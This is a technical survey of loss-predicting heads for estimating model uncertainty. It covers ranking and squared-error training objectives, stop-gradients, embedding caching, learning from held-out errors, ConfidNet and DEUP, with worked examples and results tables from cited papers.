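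A head on the final embedding cannot use information that the main model has already discarded. If a classifier has learned to recognise cats even in very blurry pictures, its final embedding may contain little information about the blur, even though its early layers still contain it. Connecting the head to layers at several depths avoids this problem, but the pooling step discards the positions of the features. Shukla and Ahmed (2021), in *A Mathematical Analysis of Learning Loss for Active Learning in Regression*, argue that this matters for body poses, where the spatial relations between features are essential. They replaced the pooling with convolutional layers, which preserve positions, and averaged only at the end.

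Neither Yoo and Kweon nor Kirchhof and colleagues report testing the other's design, so it isn't clear which predicts losses better. The final embedding is more convenient because users of pretrained models usually have it already.

### Squared error and a shrinking loss

A head trained with squared error learns to predict the mean loss at each input, but only if that mean stays fixed. The mean changes when the head and the main model are trained together from scratch. For example, a classifier with ten classes starts with an average loss of about ln 10, or 2.3, which falls as the classifier improves.

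The head's mean squared error includes the square of any overall offset between its predictions and the actual losses, which is a problem because the losses keep falling during training. Suppose that at some point the losses of different images have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the head's outputs are on average 0.5 too high because the losses have just fallen. The offset adds 0.25 to the mean squared error, while failing to predict any of the differences between images would add only 0.09. The updates will therefore mostly adjust the head's overall level, and by the time they have done so, the losses will have fallen again.

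When Yoo and Kweon trained the head with squared error, it did not predict the loss well, and labeling the examples chosen with it helped less than labeling those chosen by earlier methods.

Kirchhof and colleagues nevertheless got good results from squared error in their 2023 benchmark, probably because they started from models already trained on ImageNet, so most of the fall in the loss was over before the head's training began. If the main model is frozen, so that its weights no longer change, the problem disappears completely.

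### Ranking pairs of inputs

Yoo and Kweon's solution was the ranking objective, which ignores the size of the loss. They split each batch of training examples into pairs. For a pair with losses Lᵢ and Lⱼ and head outputs uᵢ and uⱼ, the head's loss is

max(0, −s · (uᵢ − uⱼ) + ξ)

where s is +1 if Lᵢ is greater than Lⱼ and −1 otherwise, and ξ is a positive margin, which they set to 1. The penalty is zero only when the input with the higher loss has the higher score by at least the margin. If the losses are 2.3 and 0.1 and the scores are 0.5 and 0.2, the order is right but the gap is only 0.3, so the penalty is 0.7. The update raises the first score and lowers the second. If all the losses halve overnight, the order stays the same and so does the penalty.

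On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a head trained this way eventually ranked about 91% of test pairs correctly. The figure was about 70% for object detection and about 75% for body poses.

Kirchhof and colleagues adopted the ranking objective in 2024, with a margin of 0.1, because they expected users to fine-tune the pretrained head on new tasks, whose losses could be on a very different scale. A head trained with squared error would start with predictions on the wrong scale, and correcting them would produce large, destructive gradients.

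The formula printed in their paper appears to be missing a minus sign in front of s. As printed, when the first input has the higher loss, the penalty is zero only if that input gets the lower score, which is the opposite of the rule their text describes. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reprints the formula with the same error. Anyone implementing the method should use the 2019 version.

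### What ranking gives up

Besides leaving the scores uncalibrated, ranking can get the order of the expected losses wrong.

Suppose input A always has a loss of 0.5. Input B has a loss of 0.1 80% of the time and 5 otherwise, so its mean loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.08. A head trained with squared error will output 0.5 for A and 1.08 for B, ranking them correctly by expected loss.

The ranking objective compares one loss from each input at a time, and A has the higher loss in 80% of those comparisons. Write d for A's score minus B's. The expected penalty is

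0.8 · max(0, ξ − d) + 0.2 · max(0, ξ + d)

Between d = −ξ and d = ξ this equals ξ − 0.6d, which falls as A's score rises relative to B's. It rises again above d = ξ, so the minimum is at d = ξ, where A's score is one margin above B's. The minimum would be the same if A had the higher loss in only 51% of the comparisons, or if B's rare loss were 500 instead of 5. A head trained by ranking therefore learns which input will probably have the higher loss, while one trained with squared error learns which has the higher loss on average.

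With log loss, this mistake can hide the inputs that a user most wants to find. A loss of 0.5 means the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.61, so it is always right on A, though not very confident. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.90, and a loss of 5 to 0.007. The classifier is therefore confidently wrong on B one time in five, yet the ranking objective gives A the higher uncertainty score.

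Shukla and Ahmed raise a separate objection, that the update is the same size whether the two losses in a pair are nearly equal or far apart. If the losses are almost equal and the head gives them almost equal scores, the scores are accurate, but the margin still penalizes them. For a typical pose model, Shukla and Ahmed calculated that two randomly chosen losses differ by less than 0.02 in 9% of pairs and by less than 0.1 in 44%. They conclude that roughly 10% to 43% of the updates could be noise. The upper figure is probably too high, because it treats any difference below 0.1 as a tie, and the average loss in their model was only about 0.26. If only near-exact ties count, the share of noisy updates is close to the lower figure.

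 Counting only near-exact ties puts the share of noisy updates close to the lower figure.

Their replacement uses the sizes of the losses. It converts the two losses into shares, pᵢ = Lᵢ/(Lᵢ + Lⱼ), and the two scores into shares, qᵢ = exp(uᵢ)/(exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)), then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares. The update is proportional to qᵢ − pᵢ, so it vanishes when the shares agree, and the method needs no margin. It does not fix the example above. B's average share of the loss is 0.8 × 0.1/0.6 + 0.2 × 5/5.5, or about 0.32, so A still gets the higher score. A share can never exceed 1, which limits how much a rare, very large loss can count. If such losses are a concern, squared error on a frozen main model is a better choice.

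### The conflict over shared layers

Gradients from the head's loss can reach the main model through the target loss and through the embedding e(x). Detaching the target loss blocks only the first route. The head's output depends on e(x), so training the head still changes the layers that compute e(x), which the classifier also uses.

The two sets of changes can work against each other. Suppose the classification loss moves the embedding by (1, 0) and the head's loss moves it by (−0.8, 0.6). The sum is (0.2, 0.6), so the embedding moves only a fifth as far in the direction that reduces the classification loss.

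Kirchhof and colleagues observed this conflict when they fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-Base on ImageNet together with a loss-predicting head. Both the classifier and the head got worse as training went on. The earlier remedy was to stop training after roughly 12 passes through the data, but that rules out long training on large data sets. Other methods have similar trouble. In 15 of the 22 combinations of method and network type in the 2023 benchmark, the settings that gave better uncertainty scores tended to give worse embeddings.

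Yoo and Kweon had already used a partial fix. After 120 of 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, and after 75 of 125 for body poses, they stopped the head's gradients from reaching the main model. They also had to choose λ to suit the task, using 1 for classification but 0.0001 for poses, where the main loss was only about 0.001 and a ranking penalty with a margin of 1 would have outweighed it.

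The 2024 solution puts a stop-gradient between the embedding and the head from the start of training. The head still receives the embedding, but its gradients don't reach the main model. The classifier therefore learns exactly what it would have learned without a head, and λ affects only the head's updates. In Kirchhof and colleagues' experiment, the head also improved and performed best at the end of training, so early stopping was no longer needed.

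*Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) describes PCGrad as an alternative to the stop-gradient. PCGrad keeps both gradients but removes from each the part that opposes the other. It did not work in preliminary experiments, and the stop-gradient was simpler and performed better.

Stopping the head's gradient from reaching the network can in principle make the head less accurate, because the embedding is no longer trained to keep information that is useful only for predicting the loss. Results from a related method suggest that this effect can be small. *SNAP-UQ* (2025) describes heads for very small devices that predict a network's internal activations instead of its loss. Training these heads on a frozen network with a stop-gradient kept at least 95% of the benefit of joint training. When the heads and the network were trained jointly, detaching the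 features halved the variance between training runs without significantly changing the average result.

### Caching the embeddings

With a stop-gradient, engineers can train the head alongside the main model, or they can train the main model first, freeze it, and then train the head. Kirchhof calls the two procedures functionally the same.

A frozen model always gives the same embedding for the same picture, so there is no need to compute it more than once. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore trained their heads as follows:

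1. Run every training image through the frozen main model, including all the randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured versions that training will use.
2. Store the embeddings and labels on disk.
3. Load a batch of embeddings, and compute the losses from them with the classifier's final layer.
4. Update the head, and repeat from step 3.

They did this for ViT-Large, a bigger vision transformer, on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Seven epochs produced 92 million embeddings. On a single GPU, training the head took 2 hours and 26 minutes (about 10,500 examples a second), compared with 18 days (about 59 a second) for the standard method.

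The shorter time does not include filling the cache, which requires running each of the 92 million images through the large model once. The saving is therefore greatest for someone who trains many heads on the same cache, for example to compare designs. With 1,024 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, the cache takes up about 380 gigabytes.

Kondylatos and colleagues applied this recipe to satellite and aerial images with little change. They trained vision transformers of four sizes to classify the images, froze the models, and trained heads on the stored embeddings, again with the ranking objective and a margin of 0.1. One of their data sets had a label for every pixel instead of every image, so they labeled each image with all the classes that appear in it. This gave the main model an ordinary classification loss for the head to predict.

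### Changes that did not help

Training took little compute, so Kirchhof and colleagues could try 16 variations on their design. They judged each by its R-AUROC, the AUROC of the uncertainty score for predicting whether an image's nearest neighbour in embedding space belongs to the wrong class. The figures below are for ViT-Base, averaged over three data sets that the model had not trained on. Each is the median of five runs, given with the distance from the median to the furthest run.

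| Change | R-AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (standard design) | 0.608 ± 0.004 |
| Smaller head (one hidden layer of 256 units) | 0.611 ± 0.002 |
| Larger head (three hidden layers of 1,024 units) | 0.606 ± 0.004 |
| Softened ranking, ties within 0.001 | 0.607 ± 0.006 |
| Softened ranking, ties within 0.01 | 0.607 ± 0.005 |
| Softened ranking, ties within 0.1 | 0.609 ± 0.005 |
| Blurring half of the training images | 0.609 ± 0.003 |
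| Cropping half of them tightly | 0.610 ± 0.004 |
| Covering part of half of them with a box | 0.606 ± 0.001 |
| AugMix on half of them | 0.606 ± 0.005 |
| CutMix on half of them | 0.575 ± 0.002 |
| MixUp on half of them | 0.552 ± 0.009 |
| Starting with all weights at zero | 0.500 ± 0.000 |
| Adam optimizer | 0.609 ± 0.002 |
| SGD optimizer | 0.614 ± 0.005 |
| Lion optimizer | 0.500 ± 0.000 |
| Lowering the learning rate in steps | 0.607 ± 0.003 |

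The size of the head made no clear difference, even though the largest version has several times as many weights as the standard one. Yoo and Kweon also found that making the head deeper or wider had little effect. Performance is probably limited by what the embedding contains or by how noisy the individual losses are.

The softened ranking objective drops the penalty for pairs whose losses are nearly equal, which is close to what Shukla and Ahmed recommend. It did not help here, but this is a weak test of their argument because a tolerance of 0.1 probably exempts few pairs. With 21,000 classes, losses can easily differ by several nats.

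Kirchhof and colleagues expected the added image distortions to teach the head about ambiguity, but blurring, cropping and covering images had no measurable effect. MixUp, which blends two different pictures, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another, made the results worse. AugMix, which blends distorted versions of a single picture, was harmless. Kirchhof and colleagues suspect that artificial ambiguity does not resemble the ambiguity of real photographs, and pictures made from two unrelated scenes are the least realistic.

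If every weight in the head starts at zero, the hidden units all output zero and the gradients for the weights are also zero. Training therefore never changes the weights, so the head gives every image the same score and its R-AUROC stays at chance.

SGD, the simplest of the optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates), had the highest score. But its advantage of 0.006 is about as large as the spread between runs, and the best of 16 variations will often look slightly better by luck. Kirchhof and colleagues kept their original optimizer because SGD had shown no consistent advantage in earlier tests, but they suggest that other researchers try SGD.

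## Learning from training errors or from held-out errors

A loss-predicting head learns from the main model's mistakes, and a modern network makes very few on the examples it has trained on. Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 images is right on 99.9% of them and on 90% of new ones. It makes 50 mistakes on the training images but would make about 5,000 on the same number of new images. A head that matched the average training error would understate the error rate on new images by a factor of 100.

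Multiplying every score by 100 would correct the average but not the ranking. Of the ten blurry photographs from the earlier example, seven are labelled "cat" and three "dog". A network that memorises its training set uses some distinguishing detail in each picture, such as a pattern of pixel noise, to learn all ten labels with near certainty. The losses are then close to zero, so the head learns to predict a low loss for blurry photographs. If a new blurry photograph resembles one of the ten at random, the network answers "cat" 70% of the time. The true label is also "cat" 70% of the time, so the network is wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases.

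With squared error, the head still learns to predict the mean of the losses it is trained on. But that mean equals the pointwise risk only if each label is a fresh draw that had no influence on the main model. Training labels don't meet this condition because the main model was fitted to them. The condition holds for held-out examples, which are labelled examples the main model has not trained on.

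Lahlou and colleagues warn that a head trained on errors from the training set will generally underestimate uncertainty, and criticise Yoo and Kweon's method for this. Yet Yoo and Kweon's head ranked about 91% of test pairs correctly by loss on CIFAR-10, so training losses must be of some use.

### When training losses still carry information

The best evidence that training losses can be enough comes from the pretrained heads described earlier, which Kirchhof trained for seven epochs on the losses of a frozen classifier. Their scores were better than chance on image collections that the model had never seen. This shows that the approach can work at that scale, but the explanations below for why it works are inferences.

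The size of the data set probably matters most. On the first pass through a data set, the training code computes each example's loss before the model has learned from that example, so the loss is effectively a held-out loss. The data set here had about 13 million different images, and a network trained on each image only a few times has less chance to memorise it.

Random cropping and recolouring should help a little, because each pass shows the network a slightly different picture and the loss partly reflects how well it handles new pictures. But the label stays the same, so a network that has memorised it will often still predict it correctly.

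If near-identical pictures have conflicting labels, their training losses stay high only until the network learns to tell the pictures apart. The losses then fall to zero, and the head wrongly learns to predict a low loss for them, as with the blurry photographs.

Freezing the main model keeps its losses from changing while the head learns, but losses on its training data are still not held-out losses. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem in a model that chooses a robot's movements from camera images, an instruction and similar demonstrations retrieved from memory. The paper freezes the model and trains a head to predict the error in its movements, using the same 20 demonstrations per task suite on which the model was adapted. To create more errors to learn from, it corrupts some of the retrieved demonstrations so that they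 look plausible but give wrong or useless guidance. This can teach the head to recognize bad guidance, but whether the head also learns to predict the robot's ordinary mistakes depends on how closely the artificial errors resemble them.

### A target that needs fewer mistakes

A head can also learn more from each training example if it predicts something more informative than whether the classifier was right. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained a head called ConfidNet to predict the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. This probability is the log loss in another form, since a loss of L corresponds to a probability of e^(−L).

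The true-class probability separates right answers from wrong ones quite well:

- Above 1/2, the answer must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability.
- Below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong. The probabilities sum to 1, so some other class must have more than 1/K.
- In between, either is possible. With ten classes, a true-class probability of 0.4 means a wrong answer if another class has 0.5, and a right one if no other class has more than 0.1.

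The highest class probability, the usual measure of a classifier's confidence, does not have this property, because it can be 0.99 for a wrong answer.

ConfidNet consists of five fully connected layers that read the classifier's features and output a number between 0 and 1. Corbière and colleagues trained it in two stages. In the first, they froze the classifier and trained ConfidNet to minimize squared error. In the second, they copied the classifier's feature layers and fine-tuned the copy for ConfidNet alone, so the classifier's answers stayed the same. The second stage raised the main performance measure by one or two percentage points.

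In the running example, where the classifier gives 0.9 to "cat" and 30% of such photographs show a dog, the ideal ConfidNet output is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Converting this back to a loss gives −ln 0.66 = 0.416, well below the true expected loss of 0.765. Averaging probabilities gives little weight to very large losses, because losses of 5 and 10 both correspond to probabilities near zero. This makes training more stable, but the output does not estimate the expected log loss.

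This target helps when mistakes are rare. In the example at the start of this section, a head that learns only from right-or-wrong labels has 50 mistakes to learn from. ConfidNet can also learn from the other 49,950 images, because its target distinguishes a right answer with a probability of 0.55 from one with 0.99. When Corbière and colleagues trained the same network on right-or-wrong labels instead, its performance fell from 49.9% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.5% to 49.0% on CamVid, a set of road scenes. But if the classifier has memorised every image, all the probabilities are close to 1 and the advantage disappears. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) notes that the method depends on how well a head can estimate the true-class probability when the class is unknown. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports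 that adding layers to ConfidNet left its performance unchanged.

### When ranking works and squared error fails

The ranking objective may also work better when training losses are small. In *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization*, Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise eight kinds of skin lesion in 25,331 images, along with a loss-predicting head connected to four of its layers. The head predicted the average loss for every image when trained with squared error. With the ranking objective, which they call contrastive, its predictions generalised to images outside the training set.

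Squared error barely penalises a head for confusing a loss of 0.01 with one of 0.0001, although the first image may have been much harder to learn. The ranking objective penalises a mistake about the order of that pair as much as a mistake about losses of 1 and 0.01, so it can still use the order of the losses when they are tiny. This is a likely explanation for the failure, but the falling average loss described in the previous section could also have caused it. The classifier was pretrained on ImageNet but still had to learn the lesion classes, so its loss could still fall a long way.

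The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, also rose from 73.1% to 77.9% with the head attached. Narayanaswamy and colleagues treat this as a benefit of training the two together. Kirchhof and colleagues instead saw a conflict between the two on ImageNet, so the effect of joint training seems to depend on the data.

### Setting data aside

The obvious remedy is to train the head on held-out examples. Corbière and colleagues tested this by setting aside 10% of the data for ConfidNet. They measured performance by AUPR-Error, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong answers, which is high when the least confident predictions include most of the errors and few right answers. The table also shows two methods that need no extra head. One uses the classifier's highest class probability. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many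 times with random parts switched off and computes the uncertainty of the averaged output.

| Data and classifier | Highest class probability | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet, training data | ConfidNet, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 37.7% | 38.2% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 35.1% | 38.5% | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 48.2% | 43.9% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
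| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 46.4% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| CamVid road scenes | 48.5% | 49.4% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The head trained on held-out data did worse on five of the six. On both MNIST classifiers and on SVHN, it was slightly worse even than the classifier's own highest probability.

Corbière and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors in each set. Their MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both the training and the held-out images, so a small held-out set contained fewer mistakes than the large training set. With 10% of the images held out, the held-out set has more mistakes only if its error rate is over nine times the training error rate. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was 95.56% accurate on training images and 65.96% on held-out ones, so the held-out error rate was about 7.7 times the training error rate. With 50,000 images in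 all, that gives roughly 2,000 training mistakes and 1,700 held-out ones, and the two heads did about equally well.

In the example with 99.9% and 90% accuracy, the ratio is 100. The classifier would make about 500 mistakes on the 5,000 held-out images and only 45 on the other 45,000. Corbière and colleagues showed that held-out losses aren't always better, but they did not test a classifier that had memorised its training set this thoroughly, so their results are weak evidence about such models.

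### Cross-fitting and early stopping

Cross-fitting produces a held-out loss for every example without permanently taking data from the main model:

1. Split the training data into, say, five parts.
2. Train a copy of the main model on four parts and compute its losses on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has been left out once.
4. Train the head on all these losses.
5. Train the final main model on all the data.

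With the 90% accurate classifier and 50,000 images, the head gets about 5,000 mistakes to learn from instead of 50. This takes five extra training runs. The losses also come from the copies, which are probably somewhat worse than the final model because they were trained on less data. The copies compute different embeddings too, so a head trained on those may not work with the final model's. The head needs inputs that mean the same thing for every copy.

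Stopping the main model's training early takes fewer resources. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), networks learned to look for eight findings in chest X-rays. As training continued, the training loss kept falling, even with 137,593 images, while the loss on held-out images fell to a minimum and then rose. The networks' uncertainty, measured by dropout, closely followed the held-out loss, and more data did not remove the late rise. The study did not involve a loss-predicting head, but one trained on the training losses would have learned from falling values while the held-out losses rose. Stopping when the held-out loss is lowest narrows the gap between the two losses but does not close it.

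### Why disagreement between models misses some errors

Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) relies on held-out errors throughout. Lahlou and colleagues developed it in response to a weakness of Bayesian methods. These methods consider many models that fit the data and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much their predictions differ, which is called the posterior variance. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout approximate this. When the model is misspecified, meaning that the true pattern lies outside what the models can express or what their training can find, the models may agree on a wrong answer.

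Lahlou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a method that fits a whole distribution of smooth curves to data. They gave it points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap between those ranges, the true curve went outside the predicted range. They then fitted a second Gaussian process with five extra points, and it reported almost no uncertainty anywhere. Its output did not show that the first one had been badly wrong in the gap.

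The formula for the variance explains why:

V(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

X stands for the training inputs, k measures how similar two inputs are, s² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The observed outcomes don't appear in the formula, so unless someone uses them to re-estimate k or s², five surprising outcomes reduce the variance exactly as much as five expected ones. DEUP instead used the first Gaussian process's errors to estimate how large an error to expect at each level of its variance. This produced a much wider and more realistic range in the gap.

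*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that leaving out bias also distorts the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier example, outcomes of 10 and 16 are equally likely. If every network in an ensemble predicts 12, their disagreement is 0, and their variance outputs learn the mean squared error, which is 10. The ensemble therefore reports aleatoric uncertainty of 10 and epistemic uncertainty of 0, when the true values are 9 and 1. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern in an ensemble fitted to an artificial curve. Where the curve was hard to learn and had almost no noise, the ensemble reported too much noise and little epistemic uncertainty. They regard loss prediction as robust to bias, though it requires an additional model.

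There are two replies to this kind of criticism. One of them, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), accepts and proves that the spread of a calibrated model cannot contain bias, but maintains that users can trust such a model locally. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Jiménez and colleagues measure bias against the true probability at each input, whereas the reply averages over inputs that receive the same prediction.

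The other reply is that excess risk can be low by luck where a model has hardly any data, as Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. Suppose the data leave true averages of 10, 13 and 16 equally plausible, and the model predicts 13. If the truth is 13, the excess risk is 0, although nobody could have known that. They propose averaging the excess risk over all plausible truths, which gives (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. For a prediction of 12, the average is 7, of which 6 comes from the lack of data (the posterior variance) and 1 from the bias. They tested 17 methods on 13 data sets with real inputs and artificial outcomes, and most methods tracked the posterior variance but missed the bias.

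The objection is correct about excess risk as a definition, but it probably matters less for a trained error predictor, which learns from errors at many inputs. If the predictor's only information about an input is that data are scarce nearby, it will predict the average error for such inputs, whether the model's guess happens to be good or bad.

### How DEUP works

For a main model that stays fixed, DEUP has three steps:

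1. Compute the main model's loss on each held-out example.
2. Train an error predictor, e(x), on these losses by squared error.
3. Subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, a(x). The difference, u(x) = e(x) − a(x), estimates the excess risk.

The procedure gets more complicated when the main model keeps learning. In many applications, an algorithm chooses new inputs, obtains their outcomes and retrains the model on them. The loss at an input may be large before the model has trained on it and small afterwards. An error predictor that takes only the input then has two conflicting targets for the same input.

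Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra features that change along with the main model. These include the density of the training data near x, estimated by a separate model; the variance of a Gaussian process or an ensemble at x; and a bit that shows whether x is in the training set. Suppose the main model was trained on few night-time photographs and makes large errors on them. The error predictor learns that low density goes with large errors. After the main model trains on a thousand night-time photographs, the estimated density near such photographs rises and the predicted error falls, even before the error predictor is updated.

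This arrangement also supplies held-out losses without setting data aside, because the model's loss on each new outcome can be measured before the model trains on it. To get started, DEUP uses a form of cross-fitting on the initial data. In the optimisation experiments, Lahlou and colleagues repeatedly split the initial points in half, trained the model on one half and recorded its errors on both, which gave the error predictor four training examples for every initial point.

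In several experiments they trained the error predictor on the logarithm of the error, because errors varied over several orders of magnitude. As with Harvey's variance regression, the predictions are too low when converted back from logarithms. This does little harm to a ranking, but step 3 requires the actual size of the loss.

### DEUP's experiments

The first tests involved finding the highest point of an unknown function in few attempts. At each step, an algorithm tries the input with the greatest expected improvement, which depends on both the predicted value and its uncertainty. If it underestimates the uncertainty, it settles on a local peak. On a curve with several peaks, starting from six points, DEUP found the highest one. A Gaussian process often got stuck and needed more than 50 steps on average, worse than choosing points at random. On a ten-dimensional test function, DEUP reached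 the maximum consistently, unlike the Gaussian process. Adding DEUP to TuRBO, a leading method for such problems, improved its results within a budget of 120 attempts, especially in higher dimensions. These functions have no noise, so a(x) is exactly zero. Each comparison on the ten-dimensional function and its variants used only three runs.

The second test used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to balance a pole on a moving cart. The main model estimated the future reward of each action, and the error predictor estimated the error in that figure using only the density of similar situations. The program then favoured actions with a large predicted error, to explore. Over five runs it learned faster than three alternatives, including one based on dropout and one on an ensemble. Lahlou and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Their pseudocode trains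 the error predictor on the same stored experiences as the main model, so the errors it learns from are not strictly held-out. They argue that old experiences are still partly new because the reward estimates keep changing.

For image classification, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, whose house numbers belong to none of the ten classes. They cross-fitted by class, training each copy of the main model on eight classes and using the other two as examples of unfamiliar images. The correct output for an unfamiliar image was a probability of zero for every class. The table shows how well each method's uncertainty ranked the SVHN images by their actual loss, and how well it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 images. The DUQ and DUE methods estimate uncertainty from the features of a single network.

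| Method | Rank correlation with loss, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation with loss, ResNet-50 | AUROC for separating the data sets, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.312 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.381 | 0.401 | 0.933 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.399 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | – | 0.929 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.933 |

DEUP ranked the losses best but was no better than the ensemble at separating the data sets. It had an advantage over the other methods because its training included unfamiliar classes.

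The choice of features made a large difference. With density, variance and the training-set bit, the rank correlation on ResNet-18 was 0.426. With only the image as input, it was 0.352, below the 0.378 that the DUE variance achieves without an error predictor. Adding the image to density and variance lowered the correlation from 0.419 to 0.382. This suggests that a head that reads only an embedding of the image, without features such as density and variance, may struggle with inputs unlike those it learned from. However, the error predictor here was a separate network, not a head on the main model.

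In the last experiment, Lahlou and colleagues predicted how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, using 1,385 pairs tested on one line of cancer cells. They used 40% of the pairs for training, 30% for validation and 30% for testing. They divided the training data in half so that the error output could learn from pairs that the main prediction had not been trained on.

| Method | Correlation between predicted and actual error | Share of outcomes inside the 68% interval |
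|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 11.4% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.30 | 10.8% |
| DUE | 0.12 | 15.2% |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 36.1% |

DEUP was clearly the best, and Lahlou and colleagues write that it captured the right order of magnitude. But an interval that should contain 68% of outcomes contained only 36%, so DEUP still greatly underestimated the errors.

These results are good evidence for learning from held-out errors, but weaker evidence that DEUP measures epistemic uncertainty, because none of the four experiments subtracted an estimate of the noise. The functions had no noise, and in the image and drug experiments Lahlou and colleagues used the total predicted error.

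### The missing noise estimate

The third step of DEUP requires an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, which is often unavailable. The best source is repeated measurement. Half the squared difference between two measurements at the same input, ½(y₁ − y₂)², equals the noise variance on average. For example, if outcomes of 10 and 16 are equally likely, the formula gives 18 when the two measurements differ and 0 when they match. Each happens half the time, so the average is 9, which is the noise variance. DEUP can train its aleatoric estimate, a(x), on these values.

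Lahlou and colleagues tried this on an artificial curve with added noise. The noise made the errors noisy too, so the error predictor needed more held-out data. Some estimates of epistemic uncertainty came out negative, which is impossible for a true excess risk, so Lahlou and colleagues suggest clipping them.

Subtraction also magnifies small errors in the estimates. In the cat example, the expected loss is 0.765 and the aleatoric part is 0.611, which leaves an excess risk of 0.154. If the estimate of the aleatoric part is 10% too high, the result is 0.093, or 40% too low. If the predicted loss is also 10% too low, the result falls to about 0.016.

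Most data sets have only one label per input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) argues that a model trained on such data can estimate only the total uncertainty without assumptions about how the data arose. With two labels per input, a model can learn to predict the second after seeing the first. For example, two forecasters might both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one because she knows the coin is fair and the other because he knows only that it has two heads or two tails. After one toss, she still says 50%, while he is certain of the next result. The change in a forecaster's prediction therefore measures what the forecaster did not know. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses such pairs of labels only during training.

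If no second label is available, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero and use the whole predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate. This is reasonable for ranking inputs if the noise is about equal everywhere. Otherwise, the ranking favours noisy inputs over inputs the model could still learn. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) instead estimates the excess risk from the differences between ensemble members. This method needs no noise estimate, but it misses any mistake that all the members share, which is the problem DEUP was meant to solve.

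Even repeated measurements can give the wrong a(x), because what counts as aleatoric depends on the information in the input, as in the race question from Vashurin and colleagues. Suppose the outcome of a drug test depends on temperature, but the main model's input doesn't include it. A laboratory that repeats each test at the same temperature will find little noise. DEUP would then count the effect of temperature as epistemic, although the model couldn't learn it from those inputs with any amount of training. The repeated measurements have to vary in everything that is missing from the model's input.

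### Stock rankings and a limit on error predictors

*When Alpha Breaks* (2026) adapts DEUP to a model that ranks stocks by expected return. The error predictor estimates how far each stock will end up from its predicted rank. The method then subtracts an estimate of the noise and sets negative results to zero, as Lahlou and colleagues suggested. The scores had some value for individual stocks.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, asked whether the average of these scores could show that the whole model had stopped working. It can't if only the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, because an error predictor uses only the inputs. If the inputs are the same as before, the scores are too, and no calculation based on them can reveal the change. The argument applies to every fixed loss-predicting head.

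Sanderink confirmed this with images. Combining the scores of 10,000 images detected blur and other input distortions with an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.5. For the stocks, which numbered at most 100, the combined scores identified bad trading days with an AUROC of about 0.55. A monitor that tracked the accuracy of recent rankings reached 0.72 over the same period. Still, over the final 14 months, using this monitor to decide when to trade gave a lower risk-adjusted return than trading every day.

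## When the head knows more than the model's own probabilities

Training a head takes labelled data and effort, while a classifier's self-entropy estimates its own loss with no extra training. For the cat photograph in the first section, self-entropy was less than half the true expected loss, but only because the classifier was overconfident. Gollakota and colleagues showed that a head can beat self-entropy only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong in a way that the head can detect.

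### Self-entropy for any proper loss

They study problems with two classes. Code the label y as 1 or 0, and write q for the probability that the model gives to label 1 and p for the true probability. At a given q, the loss ℓ has only two possible values, one for each label. A straight line through those two points describes it exactly:

ℓ(y, q) = H(q) + (y − q) · s(q)

The slope s(q) is the difference between the two losses, ℓ(1, q) − ℓ(0, q). The self-entropy H(q) is the average loss when label 1 occurs with probability q. For a proper loss, s is also the derivative of H.

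| Loss | Self-entropy H(q) | Slope s(q) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, (y − q)² | q(1 − q) | 1 − 2q |
| Log loss | −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) | ln((1 − q)/q) |

Averaging over the true labels replaces y with p, which gives the pointwise risk:

R = H(q) + (p − q) · s(q)

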